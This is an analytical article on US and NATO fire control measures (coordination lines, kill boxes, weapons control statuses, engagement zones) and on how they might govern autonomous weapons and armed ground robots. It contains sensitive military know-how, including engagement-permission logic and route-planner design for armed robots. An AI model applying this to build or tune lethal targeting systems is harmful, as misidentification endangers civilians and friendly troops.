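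The arrangement still caused trouble. V Corps struck targets inside the division's zone without proper clearance. It also created a second line, about 30 kilometres ahead of the troops, to separate the division's air strikes from the corps's own, but never defined it in more detail than a PowerPoint slide. This is the division's account, and V Corps might describe these events differently.

### Remedies

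Laughbaum wanted the line no farther out than cannon range. He also wanted to make it openly restrictive and to put the Army's deep attacks into the same daily tasking order as the Air Force's. Besides the events of 27 February, the best evidence for a near line is the battle of Khafji, when Iraq sent three divisions towards Saudi Arabia during the air campaign. In a foreword to Hall's study, Major General Timothy Kinnan of the Air Force points out that most of the Iraqi movement took place beyond the line, so Horner could break up most of the attack before it met ground troops. The arguments against a near line are that rocket crews had to wait an hour for clearance and that an armoured advance can overrun such a line in a day.

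Zook, an Army artilleryman, thought the existing definition would work only if the line lay at the limit of the corps's weapons and the corps could count on a share of the aircraft. He doubted that this would last, and recommended that gunners clear all fires beyond the line with the air commander, a restriction the Army had complained about.

Laughbaum also proposed moving control of the line from the land commander to the joint force commander, who answers for both services. This would remove the temptation to move the line for one service's convenience, but it would send every change to the busiest headquarters in the theatre. In 1991 Schwarzkopf was both joint force commander and land commander, and correcting one line still took 15 hours.

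Moving the line more often would let it stay close without being overrun. This worked in VII Corps's raids, where the staff knew the timetable in advance. It is harder in a fast advance, because the Air Force needed about three hours to tell everyone concerned about a new line. Pilots may also take off for a target beyond the line and arrive to find that the line has moved past it. The Third Infantry Division's answer was to have crews check in with a controlling aircraft, which would hand them over to the corps or division if the line had moved. That works as long as the controlling aircraft has up-to-date information on the ground situation.

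A commander could do without the line and open or close kill boxes one at a time. In 1991, this would have let him open the boxes around the causeway and keep those near his own tanks closed, but somebody would have to track and announce the status of dozens of boxes. In 2003, V Corps repeatedly attacked short of the line without asking for any boxes to be opened.

Francis, who had worked on deep targeting at the Army's headquarters in the Gulf, proposed replacing the coordination line and a second planning line that his headquarters had added with a "Fire Control Line", which would clearly divide the deep battlefield between the air and ground commanders. This would end arguments about what the line means, but would probably start new ones about where to draw it, which were the arguments that mattered on 27 February.

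Doctrine changed less than any of these writers wanted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint Fire Drill* (1998) describes a ten-year fight over the first joint manual on fire support, in which the Air Force opposed the other three services. The Joint Chiefs adopted the manual in May 1998 with a concession to the Air Force, which allowed a commander designated by the theatre commander to plan and carry out missions of theatre-wide importance inside a land commander's area. Within days, the services disagreed about what the agreement meant. The 2003 text kept the duty to inform, and the fire support coordination line was still a permissive measure in 2019.

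Kill boxes now supplement the fire support coordination line. The U.S. Air Force's *3 03 Summary of Key Changes* lists a clarification on how aircraft carry out interdiction (attacks that need no close coordination with ground troops) inside a kill box short of the line. NATO's air command is testing a scheme that gives a corps the airspace out to the line, divided into three or four sectors. According to an article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, it is doing so because the older measures proved "cumbersome at scale".

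### One meaning and one owner

In 1991, soldiers, Marines and pilots interpreted the same fire support coordination line differently. Hall quotes an observation from the war that the Marines took the line as authority to fire beyond it without coordination, even across boundaries, while the Air Force took it as a restriction. Anyone who acts on delegated authority needs to know whether crossing a line requires them to tell someone or to wait for an answer. A gun crew that is unsure can ask, at the risk of missing a target, but a weapon out of contact cannot.

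A line also needs a single owner who can move it as fast as the fighting moves and make sure everyone has the new position. According to the Army's deep operations staff, two VII Corps command posts were changing the line without coordinating. The logs of the corps's units record different positions for it. On 26 February the corps put a new line into force at 5 p.m., but the 3rd Armored Division, one of its leading units, did not receive it until 9:06 p.m.

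## Kill boxes and time windows

A kill box is an area of ground and the airspace above it where a commander has agreed in advance to attacks on surface targets. While the box is open, aircrews and sometimes gunners may attack there without coordinating further with the commander, and pilots don't need a controller to clear each bomb.

In their 2019 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the kill box as a measure that staffs normally build in two parts, one for the ground and one for the airspace. It is permissive for the forces attacking inside it and restrictive for everyone else, keeping out troops on the move and aircraft that are not taking part. A pilot can attack without the neighbouring unit's clearance only because that unit has orders to stay away. Short of the fire support coordination line, an open box also replaces the land commander's approval of each air strike, which he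 otherwise gives in near real time.

The US services' fuller instructions are in the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022). The center writes manuals that the services share, and it restricts distribution of this one.

### Similar names for other things

In US Army usage, an engagement area is ground where a commander plans to trap an enemy force and destroy it with all his weapons at once. He picks it for its terrain, and marking it on the map doesn't waive anyone's duty to coordinate. A kill zone is the part of an ambush site where the ambushers concentrate their fire. In reporting from Ukraine, the term has also come to mean the strip along the front where drones can find and hit almost anything that moves.

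Journalists and critics of drone warfare sometimes use "kill box" to mean a place where anyone may be killed. In military use, a kill box only determines whom an attacker has to ask before striking. Attackers still need a lawful target, so a kill box can stay open all day without a shot being fired.

The services have used the term "kill box" loosely. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces it to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany drew grids for controlling airspace quickly. In 1991 the kill boxes over Iraq and Kuwait were squares about 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) on a side. According to *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), they served mainly to keep aircraft apart beyond the coordination line.

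Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American air headquarters for the region labelled every square on its map grid of the theatre a kill box and divided each into nine "keypads", 10 nautical miles on a side. Pilots carried out interdiction in "open" boxes. While a box was open, land forces could not fire shells or rockets into it above an agreed altitude. Any other box was only a map reference, so a controller could send a crew to one to refuel.

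Officers who reviewed the war recommended sending aircraft to a kill box only when they were supposed to attack something there. Some wanted a new name because "kill box" seemed "too barbaric", but the name stayed. The first multi-service manual, published in June 2005, made the kill box a fire support coordination measure and separated it from the reference grid. A crew on its way to refuel would go to "cell 18I", and "kill box" would mean only an area where attacks were permitted.

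### The reference grid

Each American regional command used to have its own grid, so a war across the border between two commands could have left one operation with two incompatible grids. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the US military, replaced them with a single worldwide grid, the Global Area Reference System. As Nault explains in *NGA Introduces Global Area Reference System*, it divides the earth by latitude and longitude into cells measuring 30 minutes (half a degree) on each side. Each cell contains four quadrants, and each quadrant contains nine keypads.

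A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres everywhere, but a minute of longitude shrinks towards the poles. A keypad is therefore about 9 kilometres square at the equator and noticeably narrower in Ukraine or Germany:

| Unit | Angle on each side | Size at the equator | Size at 48° north (height × width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 30 minutes | 56 × 56 km | 56 × 37 km |
| Quadrant | 15 minutes | 28 × 28 km | 28 × 19 km |
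| Keypad | 5 minutes | 9.3 × 9.3 km | 9.3 × 6.2 km |

Seven characters identify any keypad on earth. In 006AG39, the first five give the cell, the 3 gives its south-west quadrant, and the 9 gives the bottom-right key, numbered as on a telephone. A controller can read this out over a bad radio in a few seconds, while a list of corner coordinates would take longer and leave more room for error. A keypad now covers a quarter of the area that an officer who learned the term in 2003 would expect.

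The 2005 rules let staffs draw a kill box along a river or a ridge, or as a circle around a point, instead of using whole grid squares. Nault warns against using the grid for navigation or targeting because a keypad covers far too much ground to aim at.

### Blue and purple boxes

A blue kill box is for air-delivered fires alone, so gunners may not use its permission.

A purple box allows aircraft and artillery to attack together, usually with a minimum height for the aircraft and a maximum height for the shells. Suppose the staff keeps aircraft above 15,000 feet and shells below 13,000 feet (about 4,600 and 4,000 metres). The captain's howitzer shell from the earlier example, fired 13.7 kilometres on a low trajectory, peaks near 1,200 metres, well below the shell limit. If she fires at the same target with the barrel at 60 degrees, the shell peaks at about 5,900 metres by a rough parabolic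 estimate, well inside the aircraft's airspace. Even with clearance to fire into the box, she can break its terms by choosing the wrong trajectory.

Aircraft and artillery fire can also be separated by lateral distance or time instead of height, according to an article from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense on the American system. The guns may fire into one side of the box while aircraft use the other, or the two may take turns. Blue boxes are simpler and suit targets beyond the reach of the guns. Where both aircraft and guns can reach the target, a blue box leaves the artillery unused, but a purple box gives crews more limits to remember while they look for targets.

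Kill box colours did not mean the same thing everywhere. Neuenswander and colleagues report that in 2008 US forces in Korea kept a separate scheme in which each colour stood for an altitude layer.

### From request to cancellation

A kill box normally begins in a targeting meeting, where a member of a component's staff requests one in an area where they expect targets. A component is the land, air or maritime headquarters under the joint force commander. The component commander whose operation the attacks will support establishes the box on the joint force commander's authority, after consulting other affected commanders. Designated staff may approve it on the component commander's behalf.

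The airspace half of the kill box then goes to the airspace control authority, who checks it against other requests and publishes it in the airspace control order, which tells aircrews which rules apply in which airspace. The ground half goes to artillery units through fire support channels as a message, a database update or a map overlay.

For years, the digital procedure for kill boxes did not work as written. Standards officials created a code for kill boxes, KILLBX, in 2005, but the software that produces the airspace control order never adopted it. The Air Force had decided in 2007 to replace that software and stopped paying for major upgrades, but the replacement had still not arrived in 2022. Fillman and DeFore concede that the 2014 and 2018 editions of the manual therefore contained instructions that crews could not carry out on their systems. Nobody recognised the mistake until a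 review in 2020. It may have lasted so long because units had found local workarounds.

A joint test in 2021 found a way to draw a kill box in the old format that artillery fire-direction computers also handled correctly. The test team published the result in the October 2022 edition. Fillman and DeFore recommend listing every box in the airspace control order or an update to it, because otherwise some participants will probably never hear of it. For targets that appear too suddenly for an update, the manual gives other procedures.

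A kill box opens at its published start time or when the headquarters that established it orders it open. It closes at its end time, or earlier if that headquarters decides. A brigade commander who wants to move troops through an open box must therefore ask that headquarters to close it and wait for confirmation. A closed box can stay in the order and be reopened, but a cancelled one needs a new order. According to Fillman and DeFore, people at every level of command still have to track by hand whether the ground and air parts of each box are open. If one officer forgets to update a status board, a headquarters can have the wrong status for a box.

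### A window from 14:00 to 14:40

Suppose a corps opens a keypad at 48 degrees north as a blue box from 14:00 to 14:40, for aircraft hunting fuel trucks. The keypad is 9.3 kilometres from north to south and 6.2 kilometres wide. At 14:00 a friendly patrol is 3 kilometres south of the box, walking north at 4 kilometres an hour. It will reach the edge at 14:45, five minutes after the box closes, so the plan is safe on paper.

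But a bomb dropped inside the keypad can still hurt troops outside it. If the staff wants 500 metres between any explosion and friendly troops, the patrol comes too close at 14:37:30, when a pilot may still lawfully bomb a truck just inside the southern edge. The patrol could halt for two and a half minutes, or the staff could draw a no-fire area 500 metres deep along the southern edge, which would close about a twentieth of the keypad to attack.

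The staff must also specify whether the 14:40 end time is the last moment for release or for impact, since a bomb released at 14:39:50 may take 40 seconds to fall. Impact is the better choice because the patrol needs to know when the explosions will stop.

Now suppose the patrol gets a lift on a truck at 14:15. It is 2 kilometres from the box and could be inside in five minutes. The corps closes the box early and calls all four flights of aircraft, but one has lost its radio and its crews believe they may bomb until 14:40. The patrol has to wait until that flight confirms the closure or 14:40 passes. If the box had no end time, the patrol would have to wait for the confirmation, which could take all afternoon.

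Extending the window is more dangerous than closing it early. At 14:35 the pilots find a column of trucks, and the corps extends the window to 15:00. If the message reaches the pilots but not the patrol, the patrol walks into an open box at 14:45, following the last order it received. An extension should take effect only after everyone the box keeps out has acknowledged it, even if the pilots lose the column in the meantime.

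### Which permissions survive a lost message

Staffs write times on measures in several ways. A sample drawing from the Joint Chiefs shows a restrictive fire area that runs for exactly two days, a no-fire area with only a start time, and a free-fire area labelled with either an eight-hour window or a start time alone. A measure with a start time but no end time lasts until its headquarters cancels it. A measure marked "on order" is already drawn on everyone's map but has no effect until its headquarters activates it. Staffs use this for successive coordination lines in a fast advance, so that a short message can put the next one into force.

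When a message goes missing, the result depends on whether the measure permits fire or forbids it:

| Message that attackers miss | If the measure is a permission | If the measure is a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of an "on order" measure | They hold fire | They may hit what it should protect |
| Renewal before the end time | They stop at the old end time | They may resume fire too early |
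| Early cancellation, with an end time | They continue until the end time | They hold fire longer than necessary |
| Cancellation, with no end time | They continue indefinitely | They hold fire indefinitely |

A permission should therefore lapse unless its headquarters renews it, and a restriction should last until its headquarters cancels it. Computer engineers call a permission that lapses this way a lease, and use leases to share data between machines that may lose contact. A lease also suits a weapon that has lost radio contact.

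Shorter windows limit the damage from a lost cancellation. If the corps is equally likely to cancel at any moment in a 40-minute window, a crew that misses the message keeps attacking for 20 minutes on average and 40 at most. But a box open for six hours then needs nine windows, and each renewal is another message that could be lost. The airspace control order is not updated often enough to carry these renewals. In past large operations, staffs updated it up to 12 times a day, or once every two hours. The renewals would have to go by voice or data link, which the enemy may be jamming.

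Holding fire can also be dangerous. If a brigade is relying on aircraft to stop a tank column, a permission to strike that lapses at 14:40 may leave its infantry to face the tanks alone. A staff that expects jamming can set a longer window for ground that friendly troops could not reach before it closes, and a shorter one elsewhere.

Expiry also depends on everyone using the same time zone. Military orders usually mark times with a Z, for Coordinated Universal Time. In a country three hours ahead, a window from 14:00Z to 14:40Z runs from 17:00 to 17:40 local time. A patrol leader who misses the Z and enters at 14:45 local time, thinking the window has closed, will find the box quiet and may still be inside when the window opens at 17:00.

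A kill box's permission for pilots to fire and its restriction on friendly troops entering end at the same time. If that time is 14:40, a pilot who fires a minute late may hit a patrol that entered on schedule. Keeping troops out for another ten minutes would remove most of that risk with little drawback.

### What an open box leaves to the attacker

The restriction keeps out friendly forces, who receive the orders that contain it. Residents do not receive those orders, and opening the box does not warn or move them. The keypad at 48 degrees latitude covers about 57 square kilometres, so if it were farmland with 50 inhabitants per square kilometre, nearly 2,900 people would be inside.

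In close air support, a controller who knows the ground clears each attack and may recognise a bus that a pilot has mistaken for a troop carrier. In a kill box, the aircrew alone must identify the target, and they may be seeing the vehicle for the first time from several kilometres up.

A no-fire area inside the box stays in force because restrictions override permissions. However, the short label that makes a keypad easy to open leaves out these exceptions. A crew that hears "006AG39, open until 14:40" knows where and until when it may fire, but not that a 500-metre circle around a clinic is off limits. That circle needs its own coordinates, which may have gone out hours earlier in a separate message. Before opening a box, the headquarters should confirm that every participating crew and battery has the current restrictions inside it. A crew that cannot confirm them should treat the box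 as closed.

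## Weapons control statuses and air defence engagement zones

An open kill box settles where and until when a pilot may attack, but not how sure he must be of his target. Air defence crews get that second instruction as a weapons control status. The U.S. Army (2020), in its manual on air and missile defence, lists three:

- Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it to.
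- Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
- Under *weapons free*, it may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

The area air defence commander declares the weapons control status for a particular area and time. He is usually the officer who commands the joint force's aircraft, and he may delegate the job. He can also set a status for one type of weapon or aircraft, so the same crew may be weapons free against drones and weapons tight against helicopters.

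A weapons control status applies to an area and sets the burden of proof for firing on aircraft there. Weapons tight and weapons free both allow a crew to fire on known enemies and forbid it to fire on known friends. They differ only over aircraft the crew cannot identify. Under tight, the crew may not fire on such an aircraft until someone shows that it is hostile, while under free, the crew may fire unless someone shows that it is friendly.

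"Hold fire" is an emergency order, separate from the weapons control statuses, to stop shooting. Crews must also stop missiles already in flight if they can. The air raid warnings white, yellow and red, also separate from the statuses, give the likelihood of an attack, and a red warning does not make anyone free to fire.

### One helicopter under three orders

Suppose a crew with shoulder-fired missiles learns of a helicopter 8 kilometres away, flying towards it at 80 metres a second. The helicopter will be overhead in 100 seconds. It does not answer an electronic challenge. The crew's missiles and those of an enemy gunship both reach 5 kilometres. With binoculars, the crew can identify a helicopter's type at 3 kilometres.

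Under weapons free, the crew may fire as soon as the helicopter comes within range, after about 38 seconds. Under weapons tight, if the crew can identify the helicopter only by eye, it must wait another 25 seconds, during which a gunship could fire first. Under weapons hold, the crew reports the helicopter and asks for an order. If the answer takes 90 seconds to arrive, the helicopter will be 800 metres away by then.

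| What the helicopter is | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy gunship | Can fire first | Can fire first | Crew can fire as it comes into range |
| Friendly, with a broken transponder | Safe unless it seems to attack | Safe if the crew recognises it | Crew may shoot it down |
| Civilian air ambulance | Safe unless it seems to attack | Safe if the crew recognises it | Not "friendly", so only the law and other orders protect it |

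The air ambulance exposes a gap in the wording of "free", which exempts only aircraft identified as friendly, although air defence staffs also have a category for neutral aircraft. The definition in the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) includes an added reference to the law of armed conflict in square brackets. The law applied anyway, but a crew reading only the older wording could overlook it.

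### What counts as hostile

The weapons control status sets the burden of proof for firing on an aircraft, and a separate list, the hostile criteria, defines what counts as proof that it is hostile. In the U.S. Army's examples, a commander may declare an aircraft hostile if it begins an attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or fails to give a proper friendly identification code. A drone may count as hostile if it is watching friendly troops. Ballistic missiles and large rockets generally count as hostile from the start.

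The missing code matters most. Identification friend or foe is a radio exchange in which a set on the ground sends a coded question and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed, its crew may have loaded yesterday's code, or the aircraft may be an air ambulance with no military code. If a missing answer alone satisfies the hostile criteria, the crew in the example may fire at 5 kilometres under weapons tight, and the friendly helicopter is in as much danger as it was under weapons free. A weapons control status therefore has to be read together with its hostile criteria.

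The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) divides identification into two kinds. Positive identification uses evidence such as a transponder reply, a radar signature or a clear sighting. Under procedural identification, an aircraft that keeps to the published route, height and time is treated as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may be treated as hostile if nobody has positively identified it. A related method extends the identity of one aircraft to others flying with it, which the Joint Chiefs compare to "guilt by association". They accept weaker identification when many missiles are coming in at once, because any that gets through may carry a nuclear or chemical warhead.

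A crew may be certain that an aircraft is hostile and still lack the authority to engage it. The authority to declare an aircraft hostile is separate from the authority to order an engagement, and a senior headquarters may keep either. Commanders normally delegate the authority to engage drones and cruise missiles to the smallest short-range units. They usually keep the authority to engage piloted aircraft at the headquarters for an air defence sector or higher, though the 2022 Army manual allows delegation as far down as a team leader.

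### Self-defence and lost contact

The right of self-defence applies under every weapons control status. If a helicopter fires at the crew, the crew may shoot back under weapons hold without asking permission. It is less clear whether the crew may fire if the helicopter attacks a convoy 2 kilometres away. In 2017 the US Joint Chiefs counted defence of other US forces nearby as self-defence. The US Air Force warns that the right "may or may not extend to defense of others" and leaves the details to special instructions, so a crew has to find out beforehand whether it may defend others.

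A captain whose crew is under weapons hold cannot loosen that status on his own authority. Army officers command the air defence units, but the area air defence commander controls their fires, and only he or someone he has authorised can change the status.

When a unit loses all contact, its human crew goes over to what air defenders call autonomous operations. The officer on the spot takes full responsibility and follows the last rules and weapons control status he received. If that status was weapons free, it should lapse at a set time, as a kill box should, because friendly aircraft may be flying home through the area. The crew could then fall back to weapons tight, which would still let it defend its post against an identified attacker.

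### Engagement zones

An engagement zone is a volume of airspace in which one kind of weapon is normally responsible for attacking air threats. The Joint Chiefs define several such zones. A newer edition of their manual appeared in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, so details may have changed.

In a missile engagement zone, surface-to-air missile units are responsible for engaging air threats. The zone may contain separate high-altitude and low-altitude zones, and a short-range air defence engagement zone for guns and small missiles near the ground. At sea, the missile zone usually moves with the ship it protects. In a fighter engagement zone, fighter units are responsible. Staffs generally draw the fighter zone after the missile zones, and may separate them by height where they overlap on the map.

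A joint engagement zone lets fighters and missiles attack in the same airspace at the same time. The Joint Chiefs consider it possible only when commanders have great confidence in their shared picture of the air and can keep missile crews from targeting friendly fighters. Such a zone is useful when the defence has too few weapons for everything it must protect, or when enemy cruise missiles fly so low that every available weapon has to be ready for them.

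A zone assigns a job, and a status governs how the job may be done. Suppose the helicopter crew's zone reaches up to 3,000 metres and a fighter zone begins above it. A bomber at 4,000 metres belongs to the fighters. The crew may not fire at it on its own initiative, even under free and even if the bomber is certainly hostile. The helicopter is in the crew's zone, but under hold the crew still needs an order. Combining zone and status gives one permission:

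may engage = ((own zone AND status test AND authority) OR self-defence) AND law

Under weapons hold, a unit needs an order to engage. Under weapons tight, it must identify the target as hostile, and under weapons free, it may fire at any target not identified as friendly. A senior commander can also order a shot outside the engagement zone, because the zone only sets who is normally responsible for engagements there.

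An engagement zone often makes a permissive weapons control status acceptable. If friendly pilots have orders to stay out of a missile zone, its crews can operate under weapons free with little risk to those pilots. In a joint zone, friendly fighters are meant to be present, and under weapons free their safety would depend on their transponders. However, the Joint Chiefs point out that civilian aircraft may use an international air corridor until the proper authority closes it, even if the corridor lies inside an engagement zone.

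### Automatic modes on warships

A salvo of anti-ship missiles can give a crew too little time to approve each shot. The US Navy's Aegis, which links a warship's radars, computers and missiles, therefore has an automatic mode, as does the Army's Patriot. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, classes both as human-supervised autonomous weapons, meaning that an operator can intervene. Such systems date from the 1980s. The crew can quickly take back control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

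Many ships carry the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun for missiles that get past their other defences. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes an operator switching on the gun's algorithm when more missiles are coming than people can handle.

Commanders exercise control mostly through choices made beforehand. An Aegis crew can decide which kinds of radar contact the system may engage by itself, based on features such as speed, height, heading and identity. For example, the crew might let it engage a low object closing at twice the speed of sound but not a slow, climbing aircraft. Crews of Patriot and THAAD, another Army missile defence system, can also exempt a single target with an "engage hold" order, which stops the system from attacking that target automatically. They use it mainly to avoid shooting twice at the same thing. In effect, a ship in automatic mode is at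 weapons free for a narrow class of fast objects close by and at weapons hold for everything else.

Automatic air defence is the best working precedent for letting a machine engage within limits, and those limits are tight. Few friendly or civilian aircraft fly at a warship at twice the speed of sound, and a sailor can switch the automatic mode off. But the Joint Chiefs warn that automatic identification on Aegis and Patriot can lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, or mistakenly protect an enemy. Patriot batteries in 2003 and the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024 shot down friendly aircraft.

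The same CNAS paper describes two weapons that show how far the Pentagon was willing to go beyond ship self-defence. CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water. Its sonar ignored surface ships and listened for submarines, and it released a torpedo when it detected a hostile one. Nothing civilian operated at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) for missile launchers matching its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because the risk of hitting the wrong target rose with the area and duration of the search. A data link would have let a person check each target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

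### The proposal to put autonomous weapons under the statuses

The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, a 2026 essay in the Claremont Institute's conservative magazine, proposes governing autonomous weapons with the three weapons control statuses. It starts from the claim that armies already control force mainly through a posture the commander sets in advance. Soldiers do not ask permission for every shot, so the absence of a human decision before each shot is nothing new. The essay never mentions Aegis, which would have been its best example. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, agree at least that asking a person to approve each strike comes too late to keep people in control.

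Critics argue that a machine cannot tell a combatant from a civilian, and The American Mind accepts that this matters where the distinction is hard to make. It argues that recognising targets in the Taiwan Strait would be "nearly trivial", because they would be large warships in a declared conflict zone with little civilian traffic. In downtown Tehran, by contrast, fighters and civilians share the streets. The status should therefore be weapons free or weapons tight in the strait, and weapons hold in the city, where a person would authorise each engagement.

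On this account, the Pentagon has already conceded that the right level of human judgment varies with the mission, because its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" levels. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*, a US counter-drone task force's handbook similarly allows more autonomy in combat than in protecting the homeland.

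The last premise is that a commander who puts a machine under weapons free would be just as responsible for the consequences as he would be for a battery with a human crew. The American Mind therefore calls for doctrine to state that the responsible commander sets the status of every autonomous weapon, that the difficulty of telling targets apart limits which status he may choose, and that he may use the loosest statuses only where targets are easy to distinguish. The public could then hold a named person to account for a specific decision.

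### "Tight" and the problem of identification

Under weapons tight, a crew may fire only at hostile targets. This status does not help a machine identify those targets, which is the step critics doubt machines can perform.

Suppose a weapon correctly identifies 95 per cent of enemy targets and misidentifies 1 per cent of everything else as enemy. In the strait, it encounters 40 enemy warships and 10 other vessels. It attacks 38 of the warships, and there is about a one in ten chance that it attacks at least one of the other vessels. In the city, the same weapon under the same order encounters 20 fighters among 10,000 people and attacks 19 fighters and about 100 bystanders, or about five bystanders for every fighter.

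The American Mind can fairly answer that this is why it would put the city under weapons hold. It could add that people must also identify targets under weapons tight, and they often get it wrong. CNAS cites an analysis that traced about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, mostly by human operators.

That answer works for the two extremes. Between them, the commander needs to know the weapon's error rate against the mix of objects it will meet, which he cannot get from a map. The rate also changes with the weather and the enemy's actions. The strait may contain ferries, and a ferry may be carrying commuters or a tank company. Even against aircraft, the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense* says that targets are difficult to detect, track and identify, partly because of decoys, ground clutter and non-military aircraft.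 A rule that tied each status to a tested error rate would be stronger than one that relied on a commander's sense of how cluttered a place is.

The American Mind also defines "weapons tight" more strictly than the manuals do. It requires a target to be "positively identified as hostile", whereas the Army requires only identification under the current rules of engagement, under which a missing code or a wrong route may be enough. Anyone who adopts the proposal should write the stricter definition into doctrine. Otherwise, a commander could publicly announce weapons tight and loosen the criteria in a classified annex.

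### People on foot

Weapons control statuses developed around aircraft, which are few, show up on radar, follow published routes and often carry transponders. None of this is true of people on foot. A farmer, for example, has no code that identifies him as a farmer and no set route to follow.

A bomber remains a lawful target for as long as it is flying its mission, but a soldier stops being one as soon as he drops his rifle and raises his hands, even though his uniform and face are unchanged. A machine that has already labelled him hostile has to detect this change, but the definition of weapons tight does not require it to check again.

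The American Mind says that ground commanders use the statuses too, and infantry leaders do give the same three orders for rifle and machine-gun fire, but they give them to soldiers who can see an enemy raise his hands. The proposal is easier to defend if it follows the air defenders' practice of setting a status for each type of target. A commander could place an autonomous weapon under weapons tight for tanks and rocket launchers and under weapons hold for people, everywhere. The crew of a tank trying to surrender would still be in danger, but the machine would not have to make the hardest judgments. This would also rule out the small drones that hunt individual soldiers, unless an operator approved each attack, so armies in a war like Ukraine's might refuse it.

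### "Free" and the unknown

Weapons free status allows a machine to attack anything it cannot identify. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the protection of civilians, by contrast requires that people be treated as civilians in case of doubt. The United States has not ratified it, but under any reading of the law, a weapon that attacked every person it could not identify as friendly would be unlawful in a town.

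Air defenders reply that weapons free never suspended the law, and that it is harmless when nobody who deserves protection is among the unidentified contacts. CAPTOR met that condition in deep water, and so does a gun firing at supersonic missiles. The condition is harder to meet in the strait, where an unidentified vessel could be a fishing boat or a neutral tanker whose crew stayed too long. Weapons tight would handle these cases better, and if recognising warships is nearly trivial, that status would barely hinder the defenders.

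Weapons free allows a crew to fire at an unknown aircraft, but a sergeant who thinks the shape looks wrong may still wait. A machine fires whenever its conditions are met, unless its designers have programmed it to wait in some cases, so for the machine weapons free is closer to an instruction than a permission. The American Mind treats the commander's responsibility as identical in both cases, but a commander who uses the machine loses the sergeant's hesitation. To restore it, he has to put it into the settings, for example by limiting weapons free to objects above a certain speed and on a course towards the ship, as Aegis crews can already do.

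## Phase lines, boundaries and limits of advance for ground robots

An armed ground robot drives towards its targets instead of waiting for them to come into range, as an air defence battery does. Its commander therefore has to limit where it may go as well as what it may attack. Infantry and tank units already work under such limits, which the U.S. Army's *FM 3-90 Tactics* (2023) lists in an appendix on control measures.

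### What each line requires

A phase line is a named line, usually along a road, railway, river or ridge that soldiers can recognise on the ground. A unit normally reports crossing it and keeps moving unless ordered to halt.

The line of departure is where an attack begins. Units cross it at a set time, so that they reach the enemy in the planned order even though they move at different speeds. A limit of advance is a phase line, usually on the far side of the objective, that no part of the attacking force may pass, though the force may still shoot beyond it. It keeps attackers from overextending or running into their own side's fire, but also stops them from pursuing a beaten enemy.

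Enemy movement triggers other measures. A trigger line is a phase line that marks when defenders should open fire on an approaching force. In the Army's example, an enemy force in the desert covers two kilometres in three minutes, and shells take three minutes to arrive after a call for fire. The trigger line therefore lies two kilometres in front of the target point. If mud halves the enemy's speed, the shells will land a kilometre in front of the enemy.

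A sector of fire is the area in which one unit or weapon engages the enemy. Several sectors can together cover an engagement area, where a commander plans to trap the enemy.

| Measure | What sets it off | What normally happens |
|---|---|---|
| Line of departure | The set time arrives | The unit crosses, ideally without stopping first |
| Phase line | The unit crosses it | The unit reports and keeps moving |
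| Limit of advance | The unit reaches it | The unit halts, but may fire beyond it |
| Final coordination line | The unit approaches it | Supporting fire stops or shifts before the unit crosses |
| Trigger line | The enemy crosses it | The unit opens fire if the commander's criteria are met |
| Disengagement line | The enemy crosses it | The unit falls back to its next position |
| Sector of fire | A target appears in it | The unit fires by priority, and shifts to another sector on order |
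| Engagement area | The enemy enters it | All assigned weapons fire together |

### A line and its condition

A phase line has no fixed effect, and one line can serve several purposes. In the Army's sample drawing of an attack, phase line ROBERT marks both where the attackers spread out for the assault and where their supporting fire shifts.

A platoon leader might attack a village with a tracked robot that carries a machine gun, using a stream 700 metres short of the houses as phase line BLUE. If the order is "report crossing BLUE", the robot should drive on. If it is "hold at BLUE until released", the robot should stop, because mortars are shelling the village and a friendly squad is moving round the right. If BLUE is the final coordination line, the mortars should shift their fire before the robot crosses.

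The stream's coordinates are the same in all three cases, so the robot needs the attached condition as well. For the hold order, its software would have to store at least:

- the line, and whether it means the near bank or the far bank;
- the event that sets it off, here the robot's own arrival;
- the action, which is to stop short, report and keep the gun within its permitted arc;
- who may release the robot, and how long a release stays valid;
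- what to do if no release arrives, and after how long.

A release needs an expiry time because it may arrive late. If it arrives after 25 minutes, when the squad is already in the village, it would send an armed robot in among friendly troops.

### Limits in a route planner

A typical route planner divides the map into small squares, gives each a penalty for slope, mud and exposure to the enemy, and finds the route with the lowest total penalty. Keep-in and keep-out areas, which drone makers already use, are easy to add because the planner can delete every square the robot may not enter. The platoon's boundaries and limit of advance form the keep-in area. Minefields are keep-out areas, and so is the village until the mortars stop.

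The Army also has narrower control measures for movement. In an infiltration lane, a unit chooses its own route between two edges, so a planner can treat the lane as a small keep-in area. A direction of attack is a fixed route that the unit may not leave, so the planner has almost nothing to choose.

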